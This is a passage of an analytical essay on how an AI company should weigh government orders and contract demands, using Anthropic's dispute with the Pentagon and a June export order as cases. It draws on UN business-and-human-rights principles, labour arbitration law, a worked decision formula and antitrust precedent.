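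A religious-freedom claim looks weak for a company like Anthropic. Hobby Lobby was closely held, so the judges could identify the people whose beliefs they were protecting, but Anthropic has many outside investors. May also concedes that an AI company calling itself religious might seem "odd or even cult-like". EFF points out that Lin's August ruling did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

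### What international standards ask

Multinational companies already have guidance on what to do when a government's demands conflict with human rights. The UN Human Rights Council unanimously adopted the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011, though they are not legally binding. Under Principle 23, companies should obey all applicable laws, respect internationally recognised human rights, and "seek ways to honour" those rights when the two conflict. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies add that companies should honour those rights only as far as domestic law allows.

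Smit, Griffith and McCorquodale say in *When national law conflicts with international human rights standards* that these standards don't make clear how a company can meet them while also obeying a national law that conflicts with them. In 2017 and 2018 they asked company lawyers and other staff how companies respond to such conflicts. Some companies read the law narrowly, delay compliance, sue or leave the country. Others disobey, openly or quietly, which the researchers call "responsible non-compliance".

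The UN's interpretive guide distinguishes laws that require a company to violate rights from laws that only allow it to. If the law falls short of international standards, the company should follow those standards. No law required Anthropic to sign the Pentagon's clause, so the principles support its refusal if the uses it feared would violate the rights to life or privacy. They offer little support for defying the June order, because switching off a model did not obviously require Anthropic to violate anyone's rights.

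The UN principles also treat a company's leverage as a source of responsibility, whereas O'Neill sees an embedded supplier's influence as a danger to democratic control. Under Principle 19, a company with leverage to prevent a customer's abuse "should exercise it". If it has too little, it should try to gain more, perhaps by working with other companies, and then consider ending the relationship after weighing the harm that leaving could do. The UN wrote its principles for companies everywhere, including those dealing with unelected governments, so the principles may give too little weight to a democratic mandate.

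Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because human rights belong to everyone and the surveillance limit protected only Americans. Breaking Defense points out that the company's general usage policy forbids tracking any person's location without consent. Anthropic can defend the narrower limit as a way to stop a government from spying on the voters who are meant to control it. That is a good argument about democracy, but the limit still leaves foreigners unprotected.

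The Global Network Initiative's standards on privacy and free expression call for member companies to interpret government demands narrowly, request the legal basis in writing, and challenge demands that appear unlawful. Its members recently discussed "reverse searches", in which police ask who typed a particular prompt into a chatbot. Abdalla describes an American child-safety case in which the government sought to identify a ChatGPT user this way. She considers that request properly limited but warns that officials could misuse the technique. The standards would help a lab answer a demand for chat records, but they offer little guidance on how an army may use a model.

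### One principle for both kinds of demand

A company can consistently obey the law and turn down a contract. This partly defends a lab that lets the government block its models but not decide how to use them, which can seem like picking whichever rule suits it. The government was acting as a customer in February and as a regulator in June. But the defense fails if the government legally orders a lab to supply a model, because it is then using its power as a regulator in both cases.

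A lab could obey when the harm from obeying can be undone, and refuse when it can't. The reasoning is similar under the United Nations' Principle 24, where companies should deal first with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. By this test Anthropic was right to obey in June and to refuse in February. But a shutdown can also do permanent harm, for example if a hospital loses a security tool during an attack. Refusing can too, because soldiers may die if a lab withholds a model. A lab has to compare the irreversible harms of obeying and of refusing, and it is badly placed to estimate the military ones.

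Due process is another possible test, but it can't decide by itself whether a lab should obey. Anthropic said the June order lacked due process, and Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, call the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best". An unfair process is a good reason to protest and sue, but if it were enough to justify disobedience, Anthropic should have left Fable running. And even if Congress openly debated and passed a law requiring labs to help with mass surveillance, many people would still think a lab could refuse.

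A more promising test is whether compliance would protect or endanger third parties. Officials said the June order would protect people from dangerous hacking, while the Pentagon's clause put civilians and Americans' privacy at greater risk. But in both cases, either choice could harm some third parties. The June order took a tool away from people who defend software, and the Pentagon believed its troops would be safer without Anthropic's limits.

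The best principle also distinguishes between stopping a company and making it take part. A lab usually does nobody an injustice by obeying a government that wrongly forbids a release, but if the government makes it supply a system, the lab shares responsibility for what the system does. A lab should therefore obey a lawful order to stop, contesting it if necessary, and refuse to take part in uses likely to do grave and irreversible harm to other people. This principle does not justify defying the government over lost revenue or an ordinary policy disagreement.

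Governments use taxes and sometimes a draft to make people take part in things they oppose. But Rawls considers conscription so drastic that only the defence of liberty can justify it, and the United States exempted conscientious objectors from its draft. An order to stop can also be a grave wrong in itself. If officials told a lab to switch off a chatbot before an election because it criticised them, and the lab obeyed, it would be helping to censor voters. The principle therefore needs an exception for orders that plainly attack basic liberties.

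The case for Anthropic's limit on weapons is stronger than the case for its limit on surveillance. A mistaken strike kills people at once, whereas a government might collect records for years before using them to hurt anyone, and a court or Congress could intervene in the meantime. As a seller, Anthropic was free to reject both uses. If a law had compelled it to supply Claude for both, it would have had a stronger case for defying the weapons demand, and should have challenged the surveillance demand in court before defying it.

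The lab would still decide for itself which harms were grave enough, so the worry about unelected executives would remain. The UN's commentary recommends independent expert advice in complex cases. If Anthropic had agreed to let outside experts decide when Claude was reliable enough for weapons, Michael would have found it harder to claim that Amodei wanted that power for himself.

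## Choosing a response, with worked examples

A lab may accept that it should obey orders to stop but refuse to take part in grave harm. It still has to decide how that principle applies to a particular demand, sometimes in a single evening. Unions and employers have long had a rule for a smaller version of this problem.

### Obey now, grieve later

In unionised American workplaces, an employee who thinks an order breaks the contract generally has to obey it and file a grievance afterwards. If the two sides can't settle the grievance, a neutral arbitrator usually decides it. Letter Carrier Connection's *Insubordination*, a guide for postal workers, quotes the arbitrator Harry Shulman, who wrote in 1944 that an industrial plant "is not a debating society". CUPE 4094, a Canadian union branch, says the rule exists because neither the union nor the employer can be the final judge of whether someone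 has broken the agreement.

John Ferreri, who worked for New York's highway authority, refused to come back for a snow-removal shift that ran from midnight to 8 a.m. The authority disciplined him, and in *Matter of Ferreri v. New York State Thruway Auth* (1984) the New York Court of Appeals upheld the punishment. The judges considered two exceptions to the duty to obey, one for orders indisputably beyond management's power and one for unusual threats to the employee's health or safety. Neither applied to Ferreri, whose contract did not clearly rule out compulsory overtime. He had not mentioned safety when he refused, and he had offered to keep working past the end of his previous shift.

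An unfair process doesn't excuse disobedience either. The Federal Labor Relations Authority's *VA Medical Center and AFGE Local 2386* (1990) concerned a kitchen worker at a veterans' hospital who refused to wear earplugs in a noisy dishwashing room. He objected that managers had not discussed the policy with his union or put it in writing. The arbitrator upheld his reprimand because the order hardly involved "flagrant and obvious illegality", and the Authority let that decision stand. It noted that even an employer who unlawfully skips bargaining is entitled to obedience in the meantime. A lab that objects only to how officials reached their decision is in much the same position.

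The rule that workers should obey first and file a grievance later has exceptions, and those for danger matter most to an AI lab. UFT's *Insubordination* advises members of New York City's teachers' union that they need not obey a directive that would break the law or put other people in real danger. According to CUPE 4094, the rule usually does not apply when a grievance could not provide an adequate remedy afterwards.

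The U.S. Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Maness v. Meyers* (1975). A Texas lawyer had advised his client not to hand over magazines that prosecutors might use against him, and the judge held the lawyer in contempt. The Court ruled that the judge could not punish the lawyer for giving this advice in good faith. The client could later have asked a court to exclude the magazines, but by then he would have given up the protection he was claiming.

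"Obey now, grieve later" is a sensible presumption for a lab that receives an order, unless the order is plainly unlawful or would put others in serious danger. It doesn't apply to a proposed contract term, because a supplier that hasn't signed is more like a job applicant than an employee. The presumption is weaker for an export control directive than for an order at work, because the worker obeys in return for a hearing before someone neutral, and export law gives a lab little chance of one. The heavy penalties for disobeying such a directive are a better reason to comply than the prospect of a fair hearing later.

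### Nine steps from demand to review

1. Get the demand in writing. The postal workers' guide includes a checklist that begins with whether the worker received a direct order or merely "instructions, suggestions, or advice". A lab can easily obey a phone call or a social media post as if it were the order. Hegseth's February post was far broader than the powers in the letters that Anthropic received five days later. If nobody at the lab can point to the sentence that requires what it has just done, it has probably made this mistake. It should prepare to comply while it waits for the text, since the kitchen worker's complaint about paperwork did not save him.

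2. Identify the authority. The lab's lawyers should find the statute, the penalty and the deadline for a challenge. A company that treated Anthropic's two supply-chain letters, which Wiley describes, as one notice could have sued in one court and missed the deadline in the other. Lawyers may also dismiss a power because officials have never used it this way. Just Security published a former State Department legal adviser's discussion of the "unprecedented" June controls, but they were binding all the same. A warning sign is an internal memo that describes how angry the officials are and cites no law.

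3. Test the technical claim. According to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI* (2026), Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. A lab in that position should write down the most alarming thing officials could mean and test for it. It is tempting to test only the example that officials have shared. A result in which every model gives the same answer is a sign of this mistake.

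4. Ask whether anyone can undo the harm of obeying. Labs know their own losses best, so they tend to count those first. A list of harms that contains lost revenue and delayed products, but nobody outside the company, is a sign that the lab has not finished this step.

5. Estimate substitution, the chance that another supplier will do what the lab refuses to do. The Next Web concluded that the Pentagon's later agreements made Anthropic's military contribution "replaceable". That is fair for military work in general, but OpenAI's contract barred the deliberate surveillance of Americans, so it wasn't a full substitute for the use in dispute. A lab has confused the two if its evidence consists of rivals' products rather than their contract terms. It should also update the estimate as rivals sign new contracts.

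6. Look for narrower compliance. The Canadian union AUPE distinguishes insubordination from refusing unsafe work, where the employee offers to do the job "only when it is made safe to do so". Management can assign safe tasks in the meantime. A lab could similarly offer to serve only verified users, or to accept a contract for every use except one while outsiders test the model. Negotiators who are angry or short of time often consider only full obedience and flat refusal. Their reply to the government then contains an objection and no counter-offer.

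7. Choose. The options include obeying and suing, or withdrawing the product, as well as obeying or refusing outright. Executives may settle on an answer first and find estimates to support it. This has probably happened if every uncertain estimate favours the same answer, or if somebody changed a figure after seeing the result. A person whose budget doesn't depend on the outcome should make the estimates.

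8. Record the objection. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order to pull its top AI*, put both Anthropic's compliance in June and its disagreement in the headline. But a lab can write a statement that works well in the press and does little in court. The sign is a text full of indignation that gives no legal ground and reserves no rights. The lab should include every serious reason at this point, because Ferreri's safety argument failed partly because he had not raised it when he refused.

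9. Set a date for review. Talks that seem to be going well can continue for months while a model stays off or a disputed use goes on. The lab has forgotten this step if nobody can say what would make it change course, or when it will next decide.

### A formula for the choice

Judges face a similar problem when a company asks for a preliminary injunction, because they have to act before they know who is right. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), a case about a supplier of surgical staplers that had dropped its distributor, Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit wrote that the judge should minimise the cost of being mistaken. He put this as a formula. If P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, the judge should grant the injunction only if

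P × (harm to the plaintiff without it) > (1 − P) × (harm to the defendant with it)

The formula counts only irreparable harm, and a judge can add harm to third parties on either side. Posner thought a loss that can never be compensated is much more serious than one that is just hard to measure. A lab should make the same distinction before it calls its own losses irreversible.

A lab can compare refusing and obeying in a similar way. It should refuse if

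(1 − s)(cT + I) > (1 − q)R + D

The left side is the harm that a refusal would prevent. To estimate it, the lab adds up the harm that obeying would do each day until relief comes, plus any irreversible harm, and multiplies the total by the chance that no other company would comply in its place. The right side is the losses the lab should expect if it refuses. A win in court cancels some penalties but can't repair all the damage.

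The table gives two examples with invented numbers. One unit is the harm done by one day of the shutdown in the first example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Suspending a model | Dropping a surveillance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Chance that someone else complies anyway | 0 | 0.5 |
| c | Daily harm of obeying | 1 | 0 |
| T | Days until relief | 18 | Irrelevant, because c is 0 |
| I | Irreversible harm of obeying | 0 | 200 |
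| q | Chance of winning in court | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| R | Penalties a win would cancel | 100 | 100 |
| D | Damage a win would not repair | 10 | 10 |
| (1 − s)(cT + I) | Harm a refusal would prevent | 18 | 100 |
| (1 − q)R + D | Expected cost of refusing | 80 | 60 |
| | Better choice | Obey | Refuse |

### Suspending a model

The first example loosely resembles the June order. Nobody else could switch the lab's model off, so s is 0. Customers can turn to a rival's model, so the lab should set a lower c. Obeying does 1 × 18 = 18 units of harm. Refusing does an expected 0.7 × 100 + 10 = 80 units, so the lab should obey.

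Refusing would be the better choice only if the lab were more than 92 percent sure of winning in court. Few lawyers would put the odds that high in an export case.

The length of the shutdown matters more, and a lab with 90 minutes to decide can't know it. If the lab expected the order to last 100 days, the harm of obeying would be 100 units and the formula would favour refusing. But a lab facing a long shutdown can also obey and sue, which may shorten T without exposing the lab to penalties. It is also unrealistic to treat R as a fixed sum for an export order, because the lab commits new violations every day it refuses. If 100 units of penalties built up evenly over the 18 days, each day of refusal would add about 3.9 units of expected penalty to prevent 1 unit of harm, so a longer shutdown would never justify refusing.

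When the review date comes, the lab should count only the future harm from obeying. Suppose it has obeyed for 70 days and expects relief in another 20. Refusing now can't undo the harm of the first 70 days, so the lab should compare the harm of the next 20 days, not all 90, with the consequences of refusing.

The lab also has to consider that the government may be right. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the model is as dangerous as officials fear, and that leaving it on would then do 20 units of harm a day. The expected daily harm of obeying becomes 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, so the shutdown would do slightly more good than harm, even though the lab is 95 percent sure that officials are wrong.

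### Dropping a surveillance limit

In the second example, a customer wants the lab to remove a ban on mass surveillance. The lab estimates the irreversible harm at 200 units and thinks there is a 50% chance that another supplier would allow the same use. Refusing would prevent an expected 0.5 × 200 = 100 units of harm and lead to a loss of 0.5 × 100 + 10 = 60, so the lab should refuse.

This answer depends heavily on substitution. Once s passes 0.7, refusing prevents less than 60 units of harm and is no longer justified. A single rival with a 50 percent chance of complying gives the s of 0.5 in the table. If there are two such rivals and they decide independently, the chance that at least one complies is 75 percent. In a crowded market, a lab's refusal will therefore often prevent very little harm.

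The court estimate matters much less here, since refusing remains the better choice unless the lab's chance of winning falls to 10 percent. The estimate of irreversible harm matters more, because if a court or Congress could stop the surveillance in time to prevent half the damage, irreversible harm (I) would fall to 100 and refusing would prevent only 50 units of harm. The lab should therefore spend its limited time finding out what rivals have agreed to and how the customer would use the records before it asks for another opinion on its lawsuit.

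### What the formula leaves out

Some acts are wrong whatever the result of this formula, and a lab should rule them out before it calculates anything. Otherwise, the formula would justify helping with a massacre if the lab were certain that a rival would help in its place, because the left side would then be zero. For the same reason, a lab should not drop a limit on autonomous killing just because a competitor has dropped one.

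The formula also omits precedent. If officials learned in June that a short export order can produce wide concessions, some of the harm from Anthropic's compliance may fall on other labs. A successful refusal can also set a bad precedent if it makes a dangerous model harder to stop.

The analysis so far also omits credibility. Abandoning a published limit under threat makes a lab's other promises less believable, including those about safety testing. But if the lab fights every minor restriction, officials will discount its next warning.

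Every input is uncertain, and measuring harm to the public and losses to a company in the same units is itself a moral judgment. Posner warned against forcing his own formula into a "quantitative straitjacket" and acknowledged that judges usually can't put numbers on its terms. A lab should try a low and a high guess for each input. If s in the surveillance example could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, a refusal might prevent 140 units of harm or only 20, and the formula can't determine whether the lab should refuse. The lab should then fall back on the presumption and its exceptions.

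### Preparing before a demand arrives

A lab can improve most of these numbers in advance. It should publish its red lines, the uses it will not support, before it negotiates with a customer who wants those uses, because officials will find it harder to describe an old, specific limit as a political gesture. The lab should also state what evidence would persuade it to lift each limit. Published limits also give employees something to defend. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that in February, workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged their companies to join Anthropic's refusal.

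Contracts should include exit terms that give the customer a notice period and help moving to another supplier, and that settle what happens to any copy of the model already on the customer's systems. A lab can then withdraw without abruptly cutting off soldiers or hospital staff who depend on its model, and officials have less reason to treat a disagreement as an emergency.

If Anthropic had been able to restrict access by user in June, some of its customers might have been spared. A lab could verify some business customers in advance and build a way to limit a model to them. But it would have to collect more personal data. Abdalla reports a technologist's point that what governments can obtain depends partly on what companies keep and whether they can link it to a person. If a lab collected passports to satisfy one agency, another agency could demand them. An outside verifier could hold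 the documents and tell the lab only whether each user qualifies.

Outside technical reviewers need access before a dispute too. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* describes agreements that gave the government access to companies' models for testing. But the lab also needs a reviewer who works for neither side, because a government agency is not neutral when the lab's dispute is with the government. The lab needs its own staff on call as well. After the June order, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

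Transparency reports can show how often a government makes demands and how often a company complies. The Global Network Initiative's *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice about government restrictions* describes these reports and notices to affected users as a way to hold both governments and companies accountable. A lab should count informal requests as well as orders, since these requests otherwise leave almost no public trace. The Initiative has also written a practice exercise on overbroad demands to remove content or hand over user data. A lab could run a similar exercise with a 90-minute deadline to find out whether its lawyers and engineers can reach each other.

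### What labs may agree among themselves

If all the leading labs refused the same use, s would be close to zero and each refusal would prevent much more harm. But an agreement to refuse could violate US antitrust law.

The closest precedent involves lawyers in Washington, D.C., whom the city paid to defend poor people. In 1983 about 100 of them agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. Within ten days, key officials believed the criminal courts were close to collapse, and the city soon raised the rate to $35 an hour. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the boycott was automatically illegal, whatever its social benefits. The exemption for people who jointly lobby for legislation did not cover it. An earlier case that protected a civil rights boycott did not apply either, because the lawyers wanted more money for themselves.

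Labs that jointly refused to support mass surveillance could reply that they were not seeking higher prices. That is a real difference, but their pact would also protect each lab from losing business to the others, and a prosecutor could call that a commercial benefit. The Justice Department, which would help decide whether to bring the case, is part of the government that the labs had refused as a customer.

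A related plan is for labs to agree to pause development. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, who studies antitrust and AI, argues that a lab that pauses on its own faces little antitrust risk, while a formal agreement could be automatically illegal. The features that make a pact effective, such as verification and consequences for cheating, also help prove it exists. Safety is a weak defence, because the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that price competition would endanger the public. The problem would largely disappear if a law required every lab to stop at the same point.

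The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have been working on new guidance for competitors who collaborate, and they extended the deadline for public comments to 21 May 2026 (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026). Guidance would not stop private lawsuits. A bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July would go further by protecting labs that share information about certain security risks or coordinate a delay to address them.

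Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by people who helped shape the bill, lists the risks the bill covers, including theft of models by China and three other countries, help with biological or cyber weapons, and loss of human control over AI. The list omits domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the bill would do little to help labs refuse the Pentagon's clause together. Labs would also have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay.

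Each lab can still decide alone to publish a limit and keep to it, and rivals can read it. Labs can probably also lobby Congress together for a law that binds them all. Their employees can act without an agreement between companies. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic hours after it sued in March, although their employers were competing for the same Pentagon work.
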